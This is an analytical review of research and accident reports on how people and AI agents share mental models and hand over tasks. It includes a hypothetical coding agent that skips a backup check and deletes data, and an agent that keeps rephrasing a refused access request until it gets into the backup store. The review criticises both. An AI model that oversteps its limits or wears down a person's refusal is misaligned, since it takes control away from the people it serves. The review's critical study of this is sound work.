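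Agreement with the AI was a crude measure of shared awareness, because the researchers had fixed the AI's answers in advance and every one was correct, so agreeing with the AI was the same as being right. Someone who understood Mars landings perfectly and knew nothing about the AI would have had a perfect score. People without the data switched to the AI's answer more often, so final agreement was about 90 percent in every group. Srivastava and colleagues describe this as over-reliance. That is a reasonable worry when people can't judge the advice, but in this experiment every switch to the AI's answer corrected a mistake.

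### Teaching people about the agent before they start

A more direct approach is to give people a model of the agent and see what difference it makes. *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* (Walsh and Feigh, 2023) reports preliminary results from a task in which people used an AI's advice to place emergency resources on a city map. The researchers varied how completely they instructed people about the task and the AI, and whether the AI had a model of the person. After the instructions, they used a quiz to check what people had learned.

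People who understood the AI but had an incomplete picture of the task scored 12.8 percent lower than people who understood both. People who lacked both kinds of understanding scored 22.2 percent lower, so not understanding the AI seems to have lowered their scores by roughly another nine percentage points. The AI's model of the person had no clear effect on the score, but people whose AI lacked such a model took about eight seconds longer and made about five more mouse clicks.

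When only the person had a model of their partner, they could make up for the AI's lack of one with extra time and effort. People whose AI partner had a model of them, but who had no model of the AI, put in little effort and did significantly worse than people in pairs where each side had a model of the other. These results suggest that if only one side can have a good model, it should be the person.

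The AI's "model of the person" needs careful interpretation, though, because the two versions of the AI differed in what they were trying to achieve as well as in what they took into account. One chose its advice to maximise the team's score, and the other to maximise its own. A coding agent, for example, could have an accurate record of everything the engineer needs and still ignore it when deciding what to do.

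In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) found that knowing about an agent can also make people less careful. They gave each of 80 people two AI agents, one suggesting where to send food and the other where to send a generator. Each agent was right half the time and produced a map that combined flooding with areas closed to the team. In some groups, the two agents processed this information differently, so their maps conflicted. The researchers told half of all participants how the agents' maps were related and how this could lead to errors.

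People who had this information decided faster and checked fewer sources. But when the maps conflicted, people without it made better decisions on average. Narayanan and Feigh suspect that the instructions created an "illusion of understanding", while the conflict made uninformed people more cautious. Their longer decision times and extra clicks fit this account.

When the agents' maps matched, knowing about the agents did not significantly affect decision quality (p = .84). In those groups, both maps were wrong on half the tasks, and the person had no correct map to compare them with, so the mistake was hard to notice, as in the database case.

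When the maps conflicted, the informed people improved by about 1.0 point per task over the 12 tasks, compared with 0.6 for the uninformed. The researchers take this as a sign of long-term benefits, but each figure has a margin of error of about 0.4, so the two groups may have been improving at the same rate. Informed people also accepted the agents' suggestions more often, but didn't get better at choosing which ones to accept. Since half the suggestions were wrong, accepting more of them is hard to count as a success.

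### Learning while exchanging tasks

People can also learn about an agent by working with it. Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave*, asked whether practising a fixed pattern of cooperation teaches people enough, or whether they need explanations too. In the pattern, a team member who comes across a task considers whether a teammate would do it better, and if so asks them to take it. An agent turns down a request if the asker is more skilled, the task is too far away, or its own task list is too long compared with the asker's. Team members can therefore propose, accept or refuse a task, but they can't amend a proposal.

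They first tried the pattern on simulated teams of five agents that knew one another's skills exactly. In the easier of two scenarios, agents that exchanged tasks based on skill finished in an average of 1,468 time steps, compared with 2,742 for agents that kept the tasks they started with. Agents that also considered distance and workload before accepting a task took slightly longer, at 1,596. The researchers suspect that they chose poor thresholds for refusing tasks, which made these agents refuse too readily.

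In the main experiment, 36 people each worked with two agents on two simulated tasks, repairing damage on a ship and searching for victims after a disaster. The agents explained their requests and replies in one task but not in the other. Afterwards, people predicted whether a particular agent would ask for help, accept a request or decline it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.74 after working with agents that explained themselves and 0.59 after working with agents that didn't. People probably learned something from practice alone, but the experiment had no group without practice, so it is hard to separate learning from sensible guessing.

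Explanations seem to have mainly taught people why an agent might refuse a task. After explanations, people mentioned workload about twice as often when giving reasons for requests and replies, but they were no better at saying which team member was best at a task. This makes sense, because anyone can see that a robot is slow at clearing rubble, but a refusal alone doesn't show whether the robot is busy or incompetent. A person who guesses wrong may stop offering it a task it does well.

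People were also about as sure of their predictions without explanations as with them. Those who learned from practice alone seemed unaware that their model was less accurate.

Schadd and colleagues conclude that the better models did not improve team performance, but the only performance results they report are people's ratings of how smoothly the teamwork went and how much effort it took, not a comparison of finishing times. They also report a significant difference in effort in the statistical table (p = .012) but none in the text. The study therefore leaves open whether the explanations improved the division of tasks. The agents stored an estimate of each teammate's skills and could revise it after a refusal, but they had no record of what the person believed about the agents.

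### Looking back after the task

In an after-action review, soldiers or medical teams review a finished task to find out what went wrong and why. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets a person do this with an agent after they have built a house together in Minecraft. The person can replay the session from both players' points of view, with marks on the timeline where the agent made a decision. A language model answers questions about the agent, using a description of how the agent works and a log of what happened. For example, if the agent kept chopping wood when the person already had plenty, the person could ask which phase of its decision rules the agent was in.

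Gu and colleagues describe the tool and propose an experiment but report no results from participants, so there is no evidence yet that the reviews change anyone's mental model. In the experiment, people would build three houses, with or without a review after each. The researchers would introduce faults into what the agent perceives, decides or does, and see whether people could work out what was wrong. This would be a better test than asking people whether they feel they understand the agent, because the researchers could check each answer against the fault they introduced.

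The language model could itself mislead people. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models used a robot's logs to explain its behavior, and the explanations were clear but not consistently accurate. A person reviewing the database incident might get a fluent explanation of why the agent skipped the backup check, but one that had little to do with what happened.

No experiment described here compares learning before, during and after the same task, but each approach has an obvious weakness. Teaching people beforehand is quick, but the teacher has to know what will matter, and Narayanan and Feigh's results suggest that it can make people overconfident. While people are working, they see real examples but may be too busy to think about them. A review afterwards gives them time to think and to ask about things that nobody expected. But it comes too late for the job just finished,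 so it suits work that the pair will repeat and can undo. An engineer whose agent treats her remarks as proof, for example, needs to know this before the agent deletes anything.

### Comparing a person's answers with a program's

The experiments measured very different things under the name of a shared model.

| Experiment | How the researchers created or measured the model | What the agents stored about the person |
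|---|---|---|
| Gervits and colleagues | Gave two robots the same knowledge base | Rank and orders, but no knowledge or goals |
| Hanna and Richards | Asked people to rate the shared model | Inferred intentions |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Counted matching decisions | Nothing, since its answers were fixed |
| Walsh and Feigh | Taught people about the task and the AI, then gave them a quiz | The team's score as a goal, in one version |
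| Schadd and colleagues | Asked people to predict the agents' behavior | Estimated skills |

With two people, a researcher can ask both the same questions and compare their answers, as Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner did with pairs of students. This method assumes that the answers reflect what guides each partner's actions, which is reasonable for students but doubtful for a program. The simple agents in many of these experiments couldn't answer such a questionnaire. A language model could, but because it was trained on so much human writing, it might give very human answers regardless of what it was about to do. It could then score highly for similarity with an engineer who had no idea how it worked. In a team of two AI members and one person, the researcher also has no second person's answers to use instead.

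An agent's stored data can't fully replace its answers either. Walsh (2023), in *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, describes a method for inferring a person's decision strategy from the information they look at and the choices they make. A program could then classify people by whether they relied on a few sources of information or many. According to figures from Walsh and Feigh, its classifications matched those from a statistical analysis of the same people's behavior about 92 percent of the time in one simulated city and 81 percent in another. These figures therefore measure agreement with another program's interpretation of the behavior. Walsh notes that this work didn't test whether knowing someone's strategy helps a team decide better.

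It is easier to check a person's model of an agent, because the researcher can know the truth about the agent. In another of Walsh's experiments, 32 people judged how many of its requirements an AI had met. They were about 96 percent accurate when it had met none and 90 percent accurate when it had met all, but only about 80 percent accurate in between, where they tended to push their ratings towards all or nothing. This method measures whether the person is right about the agent, without needing a model from the agent for comparison. The error matters for dividing tasks, since someone who thinks of an agent as simply good or bad will have trouble deciding which jobs to give it.

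A researcher could test both the engineer's model of the agent and the agent's model of the engineer by asking each to predict what the other will do, then comparing the predictions with what happens. Schadd and colleagues asked people to predict what the agents would do, but the agents made no predictions about the person that anyone could check.

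## Experiments in which tasks change hands

Someone who can predict an agent well may still lose track of the work when the agent takes over a task or hands one back. A few researchers have studied these handovers. In some of their experiments the agent decides when a task changes hands, and in others the person and the agent decide together.

### Handovers with and without consent

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) compared forced and voluntary handovers, and varied how much the machine displayed. The participants were 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flying hours. Each worked on four simultaneous tasks in a desktop simulation: putting out warning lights, retuning radios on hearing a call sign, keeping a drifting circle on a target, and balancing the fuel in two tanks. An automatic system could take over any of them, but it scored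 only 80 to 85 percent on each, about as well as a beginner or slightly better, so handing it everything was not always a good idea.

The system estimated workload from what was happening on the screen. It used scores that the researchers had calculated in advance for all 192 combinations of tasks, in place of the heart and eye signals that a real adaptive system might use. When the score passed an upper limit, the system picked the task whose removal would reduce workload the most. With forced handovers, it took that task and gave one back when the score fell below a lower limit, and the aviator couldn't overrule it. With voluntary handovers, it turned a switch red to suggest giving up a task or green to suggest taking one back, and the aviator decided. The transparent version added a panel showing the estimated workload and the limits, while the opaque version had only the switches. Each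 aviator spent ten minutes with each of the four combinations of handover type and display.

Vogl and colleagues report effect sizes as η² (eta squared), here the share of variation associated with one factor after setting the others aside. The handover method had an η² of .58 for situation awareness and .34 for trust, and no significant effect on workload. The display had an η² of .35 for workload and .29 for awareness, and no significant effect on trust (p = .098). The researchers conclude that transparency raised workload, voluntary handovers improved comprehension and trust, and opaque displays with voluntary handovers worked best overall.

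These effects are large, but each combines several measures, and η² doesn't show its direction. The averages for individual measures support only part of the conclusion.

| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
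| Workload questionnaire (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Looking at the fuel task while the system had it | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Aviators understood more when handovers were voluntary, whichever display they had. This may partly reflect how comprehension was measured, since one question was which tasks the system had recently taken over, and an aviator who had flipped the switch would easily know the answer. But a handover needs to leave people knowing who has which task. If the engineer in the database case had needed to approve the transfer of the backup check, she would at least have known that someone had to do it.

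However, voluntary handovers seem to have taken some attention away from the screen. Scores for simply perceiving what was there were lower when handovers were voluntary, at 0.51 compared with 0.62 for the opaque display and 0.60 compared with 0.66 for the transparent one.

The case against transparency is much weaker. Workload ratings barely differed between the four combinations. The display had its biggest effect on multitasking efficiency, where the averages favor the transparent version but the study's text reports that the opaque one did better. The averages and the text also disagree about predictions of what would come next. The researchers reversed the sign of some workload scores so that a higher number always meant more workload, which may have caused some of the confusion. Until someone resolves these contradictions, the experiment is poor evidence for hiding what an automated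 system is doing. The transparent display also let aviators adjust how the system made its decisions, so the two versions differed in more than the information they showed.

The trust result depends mostly on where people looked. Their questionnaire ratings of the system hardly changed, but they watched the fuel task more after a forced handover, which the researchers count as distrust. A system that scores 80 percent needs some monitoring, so watching it less doesn't necessarily mean people's trust is better calibrated.

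A laboratory task battery also leaves out the main reason for forced handovers, which is that there may be no time to ask, as with the Air Force's collision avoidance system. Nothing in the simulation would crash while the system waited for a reply, so voluntary handovers had an advantage they might not have in a cockpit. Vogl and colleagues accept this limitation and would keep forced handovers for emergencies.

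Changing the division of work during a job seems to help on average. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies that compared this approach with fixed automation or with doing everything by hand. (This is a different Johnson from the one behind Coactive Design.) Changing the division reduced workload by about 0.50 standard deviations and improved trust by about 0.40, performance by about 0.35, and safety measures such as responding to failures by about 0.30. The performance and safety estimates are uncertain, with plausible ranges of 0.10 to 0.60 and 0.05 to 0.55, respectively.

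Those averages don't show whether the person or the system should decide when to switch, because Johnson combined systems that switch by themselves with systems that let the person switch. In experiments by Sauer and colleagues, which the review covers, people under high stress who controlled the changes themselves worked more actively and felt more confident than those whose system controlled the changes.

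The benefits also depend on what prompts the machine to act. Johnson found that they were largest when systems responded to the operator's estimated state, as in the aviator experiment, and smaller when systems responded to events. They were smallest and least consistent when systems stepped in in response to poor performance, which sometimes left people more tired and anxious. Losing a task for doing it badly probably feels like a reprimand. It may also take away the practice a person needs to improve, but only two of the studies tested how well people did the work by hand afterwards. One found no significant difference and the other found a slight decline.

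### When both try to steer

A forced handover can also go unnoticed. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010) staged such a handover in *Authority sharing in human-robot systems*, where participants remotely steered a ground robot to identify targets. While a participant was concentrating on a target, a hidden experimenter triggered a fake battery failure and the robot started driving back to base. The battery icon turned from green to orange, the mode indicator blinked twice as it changed from "manual" to "supervised", and "Return to base" appeared in green. The operator and the robot now had different destinations, and the robot followed its plan without taking the operator's into account.

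Only four of the 14 participants understood what was happening, which took them between 6 and 35 seconds. The other ten kept trying to identify the target, nine of them for 50 seconds, the longest time in the results.

An eye tracker recorded which of the three signs each person looked at. Of the ten who didn't understand, three looked at none of the signs, five looked at only one, and two looked at both the new mode and "Return to base". All four who understood had looked at the battery icon and at least one other sign. People seem to have needed to see the reason for the robot's behavior as well as the behavior itself. With so few people, this is only a hint, and those who understood may have checked the battery because they already suspected a fault.

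In a second experiment, with 12 people, the researchers made the conflict much harder to miss by replacing the camera view that the operator was staring at with a four-second message, "Battery failure, robot returning to base". Everyone then looked at all three signs, and ten people gave up control immediately. The other two said they had understood the message but wanted to stay near the targets, because they thought the battery would last long enough. One kept control for 26 seconds and the other for 50.

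Going from four people in 14 to all 12 is a big improvement, even though the comparison is between two separate experiments. But the message both interrupted the operator and gave the reason and the plan in one short sentence, and either could have caused the improvement. Blanking the view for four seconds would also be a bad idea if the robot were driving near people.

Better transparency had cleared up the misunderstanding, but the two operators who kept control disagreed with the robot. They may have been right, since they could judge how much the target was worth. They had no way to resolve the disagreement, because they couldn't ask the robot for another minute and it couldn't tell them that the battery wouldn't last that long.

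Mercier and colleagues suggest making the rules for such conflicts explicit by splitting authority into three rights. Suppose two parties share a steering wheel. A party with access may use the wheel when the other lets go. A party with preemption may take it from the other at any time. A party with a control guarantee is assured that the other won't take it. If both have only access, each has to wait for the other to let go, and if both can preempt, they can keep taking the wheel from each other indefinitely.

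This is a useful check on whether a person's authority is real. Even if the engineer has a stop button for the script, she may not be able to preempt the agent. If the agent has a control guarantee until the change is finished, perhaps because stopping halfway would damage the data, the button won't work when she most needs it. She should know that before the script starts.

### Agreeing on kinds of task in advance

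Two parties in a hurry can't easily discuss who should do what, but they can avoid some of those discussions by agreeing beforehand on which kinds of task each will take. He, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction of Thoughts*, built a system for making such agreements and tested it with 40 students who labelled pictures together with an AI. The pictures showed ordinary things like dogs and sailboats, but distortions such as blurring, rotation or added noise made them hard to recognise.

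The system records how accurately each partner labels each kind of picture. The person and the AI each list the kinds of picture that the person should handle, and the system merges the two lists. The researchers call the result a "capability-aware shared mental model".

A short example makes the merging clearer. Each kind of picture is a row of ones and zeros, with one position per distortion. Say the positions stand for blurred, rotated and noisy. The person offers to take pictures that are blurred and rotated, which is [1, 1, 0]. The AI proposes that the person take pictures that are blurred and noisy, which is [1, 0, 1]. The system can combine these in two ways:

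- **AND** keeps only the distortions that both named. This gives [1, 0, 0], so the person gets every blurred picture. If they named nothing in common, the person's proposal stands.
- **OR** keeps every distortion that either named. This gives [1, 1, 1], which covers only pictures with all three. But if the result matches neither proposal, as here, the system uses the person's.

The AND rule can therefore give the person more work than either side suggested, since neither proposed that she take every blurred picture. Under the OR rule, the AI's proposal matters only if it includes everything the person named and something more. In the experiment, the AND rule tended to produce better assignments, especially when the AI could name combinations of distortions, though only ten people used each version.

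This is negotiation only in a loose sense. Each side makes a proposal, and the person can revise hers after every 30 pictures, but a formula determines the result. The AI can't object to the result or give a reason for its proposal. The person has more freedom, because during most of the experiment an assignment was only a warning sign above a picture, suggesting that she shouldn't rely on the AI's label.

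The students attended three sessions, at least a day apart. In the first, they labelled 120 pictures alone and then saw the correct answers, which gave both partners a record of where each did well. In the second, they labelled 180 more with the AI's labels available. The system assigned these pictures using only the person's list. The third session was the same, except that the system used the merged list.

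People were more accurate with the merged list than with their own (p < .05). Even including negotiation, they spent over 30 percent less time on each picture than when working alone, and almost 25 percent less than when they could see the AI's labels but had no assignments.

For the last 30 pictures in the second and third sessions, the person labelled only the pictures assigned to her, and the AI's labels were used for the rest. With the merged list, these teams were more accurate than people who looked over every picture with the AI's labels shown and no assignments (p < .001).

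This may be because assignments can help as much by telling people when to ignore the AI as by telling them when to rely on it. The AI was extremely inaccurate on upside-down silhouettes with a changed texture. On these, people did worse when they could see its labels than when they worked alone, and the assignments brought them back close to their own level.

The main weakness is that everyone used the merged list last, after labelling 300 other pictures. He and colleagues say that a pilot study showed practice effects small enough to ignore, but varying the order would have been more convincing. The AI's strengths also stayed fixed throughout, and the first session had an answer key. An engineer rarely has either advantage, so she may not find out that her agent is careless about backups until she needs one, and the next software update may change what the agent is good at.

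### A robot that asks for help

MICoBot, a system for a wheeled robot with an arm, takes into account whether its partner is willing to do a task. Sorting tasks in advance doesn't help when a partner is able but unwilling. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, tested the system with 18 people in a mock apartment. Each person sat on a couch, free to do other things, while the robot worked on one of three jobs: opening a package and pouring it into a bowl, assembling a toy car, or packing a gift box. Either could start a conversation and propose, accept or refuse a step. Every job included at least one step the robot couldn't do.

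The robot compares two costs for each step:

cost if the robot does it = T_R

cost if the person does it = α × T_H ÷ p

T_R and T_H are the times that the robot and the person are likely to need. The factor α is how much more the person's effort counts than the robot's, and p is the probability that the person will agree. The robot looks for the division of all the remaining steps with the lowest total cost, within whatever limits the person has set. (The researchers write this as maximising a sum of negative numbers, which comes to the same thing.)

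The robot's expected time includes the risk of failure. Say it needs 40 time units when it succeeds, which happens 80 percent of the time, and otherwise gives up after 140. Its expected time is then 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 140 = 60. If the person would need 10 units and human effort counts triple, asking is the better choice when

3 × 10 ÷ p < 60, or p > 0.5

so the robot asks if it thinks consent is more likely than not.

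| Chance of consent | Cost of asking | Cost of doing it itself | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33 | 60 | Asks |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | Asks |
| 40% | 75 | 60 | Does the step |

The robot learned how long it took to do each action by attempting each one about 100 times in a simulator. A language model estimated how long the person would need and, with a separate prompt, estimated the person's willingness from the conversation so far. If the person said who should do a step, the robot treated this as a constraint on how to divide the work. When it couldn't satisfy all the constraints, it dropped the most recent one first and explained what it couldn't do.

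Dividing by p, the probability that a person consents, treats reluctance as slowness. At a 50 percent chance of consent, ten units of work count as twenty. This reasonably represents the time lost to refusals, but it leaves out how irritating the requests might be. The formula also ignores how much damage a failed step could do, except through the time it takes. For example, it would rate deleting a database column as very well suited to the agent because the deletion takes only seconds.

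Each participant also worked with a comparison robot, for which a language model directly chose how to divide the work. The model was given information about the robot's skills and told to put success first and human effort second.

| Job | Jobs completed: MICoBot | Jobs completed: comparison | Person's share of steps: MICoBot | Person's share of steps: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package | 100% | 83% | 27% | 29% |
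| Toy car | 67% | 0% | 60% | 5% |
| Gift box | 67% | 0% | 35% | 21% |
| All | 78% | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The difference in overall success was statistically significant (p = .007). But people did more than twice the share of steps with MICoBot, so the extra help might explain its success. To test this, Yu and colleagues calculated how well a robot would do if it got the same amount of help but gave steps to the person at random. MICoBot still did better, even though the calculation assumed that the person always agreed and that the random robot's skills never failed.

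That control rules out the idea that any extra help would have been enough, but random assignment is a weak baseline. The robot could not do four of the toy car's eight steps. If each step has a 60 percent chance of going to the person, she gets all four on the first try only about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴).

In another, more useful calculation, they assume that the robot does every step it has any chance of completing and a perfectly willing person does the rest. This would complete 44 percent of the jobs, far fewer than MICoBot did. MICoBot also asked for help with steps that it could do but often got wrong, so a good part of its success seems to come from accounting for its own weaknesses. The trials with people don't show how much the conversation added to that success.

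In simulated trials, the results were slightly worse than with the full system when only the robot could start a conversation. They were much worse when only the person could, because the robot couldn't ask for help with the steps it was unable to do. Language models played the people, so the trials are weak evidence of whether real people would speak up.

Of the real participants, 78 percent preferred MICoBot, perhaps as much because it finished the job as because of how it talked. On the package job, which both robots usually finished, people rated their communication almost the same, at 3.7 and 3.8 out of 5.

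MICoBot can discuss who does each step, but the steps themselves are fixed. One participant packing the gift box wanted to smooth the tissue paper and asked the robot to lift the toy car out of the way. The robot answered by asking for help with the lid. When the participant asked again, it said it wouldn't be able to wrap the ribbons, and the participant gave up and put the lid on. An engineer who wanted to add a backup check to a similar agent's plan would have the same problem, because the agent could negotiate who does the existing steps but couldn't add a new one.

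### When persuasion stops being negotiation

MICoBot made about 52 requests, and its conversations raised the share that people accepted from 55 to 86 percent, which means about 16 refusals became acceptances. The comparison robot's share rose from 70 to 75 percent, but it made only about 16 requests, so the increase amounts to roughly one changed answer.

Yu and colleagues treat the increase as evidence that two-way conversation works. It could be, but the acceptance rate doesn't show how the robot got people to agree. In one exchange, the robot offered to fetch the scissors if the person would open the package. That is negotiation, because the robot changed its offer and was honest about what it couldn't do. The rate would have been just as high if the robot had got the person to agree by asking again in a sweeter tone or pretending that it couldn't use its arm.

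An exchange can reasonably be called a negotiation if either side can refuse and have the refusal stand. The other side should then change the offer, add a relevant fact or drop the matter. Persuasion with true and relevant reasons can be part of negotiation. It stops being negotiation when a person has understood a request and refused it, and the robot keeps pressing the same request until she gives in.

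People in the experiment could refuse a step, but if they twice refused one that the robot couldn't do, the trial ended and the job failed. Someone who had volunteered for a study and wanted to be helpful might have agreed just to avoid that.

The formula also puts the most pressure on people when refusing matters most, which is when the robot can't do the step itself. A refusal lowers the robot's estimate of p. If the robot can do the step, it then becomes more likely to stop asking and do the work, which respects the person's wishes quite well. But if it can't, its expected time is the limit of 600 units. With the same numbers for the person, the formula then favors asking whenever the chance of consent is above 5 percent (30 ÷ 600), even if she has made it very clear that she doesn't want to help.

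With the coding agent, such a step might be opening the backup store, which only the engineer can authorise. She refuses because of a security rule. An agent that rephrases its request every ten minutes may eventually get access, and its acceptance rate would be higher than that of an agent that accepted her first answer. Webb and colleagues found that people's trust recovered when a robot gave a reason for its own refusal, but an agent should accept a person's refusal whether or not she gives a reason that satisfies it.

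### Feeling that the agent does more

Work can also shift without anyone asking, when one partner does less. Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, looked for this among 60 people who each played 50 short games of Overcooked with the same agent. Half could see the agent's intentions at three levels (overall goal, next step and immediate movement), while the other half saw only the game.

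People who could see the intentions trusted the agent more (p = .028) and thought it contributed more to the team (p = .019). Their scores were no better (p = .37). The researchers conclude that sharing intentions led people to delegate more control to the agent.

Le Guillou and colleagues inferred delegation from the questionnaire about the agent's contribution, but their measurements don't quite show it. Players had no way to assign the agent an order. A comparison of the ratings with the number of useful actions each partner took showed that seeing the agent's intentions changed players' impression of its share of the work more than the share itself. Players who could see the intentions pressed fewer keys than other players (p = .046) but performed about as many useful actions, such as picking up onions and serving soup. They probably wasted fewer movements rather than leaving more of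 the work to the agent. The number of victims left for the robot in the RescueBot experiment is better evidence of delegation.

It is also doubtful that delegating more would have helped in this game. Teams tended to score higher when the agent contributed less and the person did more. This may be because skilled players got to the onions first, so it doesn't prove that relying on the agent was a mistake. But it gives no reason to think the players' extra trust was better calibrated, and someone who overestimates her partner's share of the work may leave undone tasks that neither of them has taken on.

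## What accident reports, field studies and usage logs show

Outside the laboratory, people and agents divide work with higher stakes than a game like Overcooked, where leaving a soup on the counter loses a team a few points. Researchers don't control the conditions there, so it is harder to tell what caused what. But accident reports, field studies and usage logs can cover what experiments can't, such as a plane crash or eight months of a team's stored goals.

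### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, published its final report in 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

The division of tasks was vague before anything went wrong. At about two o'clock the captain went to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. The one in the right seat was flying and was supposed to stand in for the captain. The captain had only implied this, and he had done so before waking the other copilot, who had more than twice as many flying hours. The BEA thinks the roles probably seemed clear to both men, but once the problems began, the more experienced copilot gradually took the lead without a formal handover.

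Ten minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected with an alarm, and then the automatic thrust control disconnected too. The copilot in the right seat said "I have the controls", and his colleague acknowledged it. Both knew who was flying, but not why the autopilot had stopped. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the screen listed only the consequences of that disagreement.

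The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up much too far, and the aircraft climbed. He never said what he was aiming for, and his colleague couldn't easily see how he was moving the sidestick. The colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend, but his corrections were too small. Within a minute the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The remedy is to lower the nose. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it.

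The BEA suggests that the pilot may have believed the aircraft was flying too fast, or that its computers would not let it stall. They normally prevent a stall, but that protection had gone when the speed readings failed. Two other features of the automation may have misled him:

- **The flight director** is a pair of crossbars on the display that show a pilot how to steer. The autopilot stays off until someone presses a button, but the crossbars came back by themselves, in a new mode. Just before the long stall warning they indicated a climb.
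- **The stall warning** stopped whenever the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings behind it. Later in the fall, lowering the nose, which was the right thing to do, made the readings valid and set the warning off again. Raising the nose silenced it. At least twice, the pilot seems to have responded to the warning by raising the nose.

A person who built a mental model of the aircraft from that second pattern would have learned the opposite of the truth.

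At 2:11:37 the more experienced copilot said "controls to the left" and took over. His colleague took control back almost immediately, without saying anything, which the BEA could not explain. The captain returned a few seconds later, but the copilots could tell him little more than that they had lost control and tried everything. The recording ends less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

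The first handover, from machine to pilot, happened without a proposal or an answer, which is hard to avoid when instruments fail suddenly. Both copilots noticed the change, but they didn't know the reason for it, which they needed to do the task. Later, one copilot announced that he was taking the controls, and the other took them back without agreeing or objecting. A spoken answer might not have saved them, since nobody had recognised the stall.

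Air traffic controllers left a task undone in much the same way as the engineer and her agent. The controller in Brazil assumed his colleague in Dakar would call if the flight failed to appear. The Dakar controller was waiting for a third controller, on the island of Sal, to tell him it had arrived. About six hours passed between the last message the crew should have sent and the first official alert. An earlier alert could not have prevented the crash, but the delay held up the search.

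### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system had been driving for 19 minutes, with one operator in the driver's seat. The 2019 report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the seconds before the crash in unusual detail.

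| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
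| 1.2 | Finds that it can't steer around her, and holds back braking for one second without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |

Whenever the system changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never recognized that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had deliberately added the one-second delay before braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, while the car travelled about 60 feet.

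The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it seldom fails. Uber had made her job harder five months earlier by cutting the crew from two operators to one. Until then, one person had watched the road while the other took notes on the system.

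In this case, Uber and the operator had settled the general division of work in advance. Uber's procedures told her to watch the road and intervene in emergencies, and she had trained for it. But when the emergency came, the system left it to her without the first step of alerting her, because its designers assumed she would already know.

An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late, since the NTSB found that the operator could not avoid the collision once she looked up. A useful alert would have had to come earlier, perhaps when the system kept reclassifying what it had detected, though an operator might soon ignore alerts if the car sent one for every uncertain detection. The NTSB also calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin responding. The operator therefore had the authority and probably the time to act, which makes her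 a poor example of a "moral crumple zone", although Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly.

After the crash, Uber ended the braking delay, left the Volvo's own emergency braking switched on, and put a second operator back in the car. It also installed a camera that alerts the driver and informs a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Most of Uber's changes did not rely on explaining the system better in real time.

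### Two crashes in hands-free mode

A camera of this kind can also be wrong. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two accidents eight days apart in 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 miles an hour while using BlueCruise, which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The two crashes killed three people. The records show no braking or steering by either the driver or the car before impact.

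Ford's system monitored drivers' gaze and alerted those who looked away from the road for too long. But a brief glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without triggering an alert. The San Antonio driver, distracted by the car's infotainment system, repeatedly looked away from the road, with only minimal glances back. The system also couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight, and the Philadelphia driver was probably using her phone.

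The driver in such a car is still responsible for watching for hazards, and the camera is meant to check that she is doing so. This check is the fourth step of a negotiation, in which both parties register who has the task, but the camera measured only where she was looking. The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about automation than the San Antonio crash because the Philadelphia driver was also speeding through a work zone and, according to the NTSB, impaired by alcohol.

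Ford told CNN, in a story carried by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is consistent with the NTSB's criticism, because a monitoring system can work as designed and still register a glance as attention.

### What an investigation can't recover

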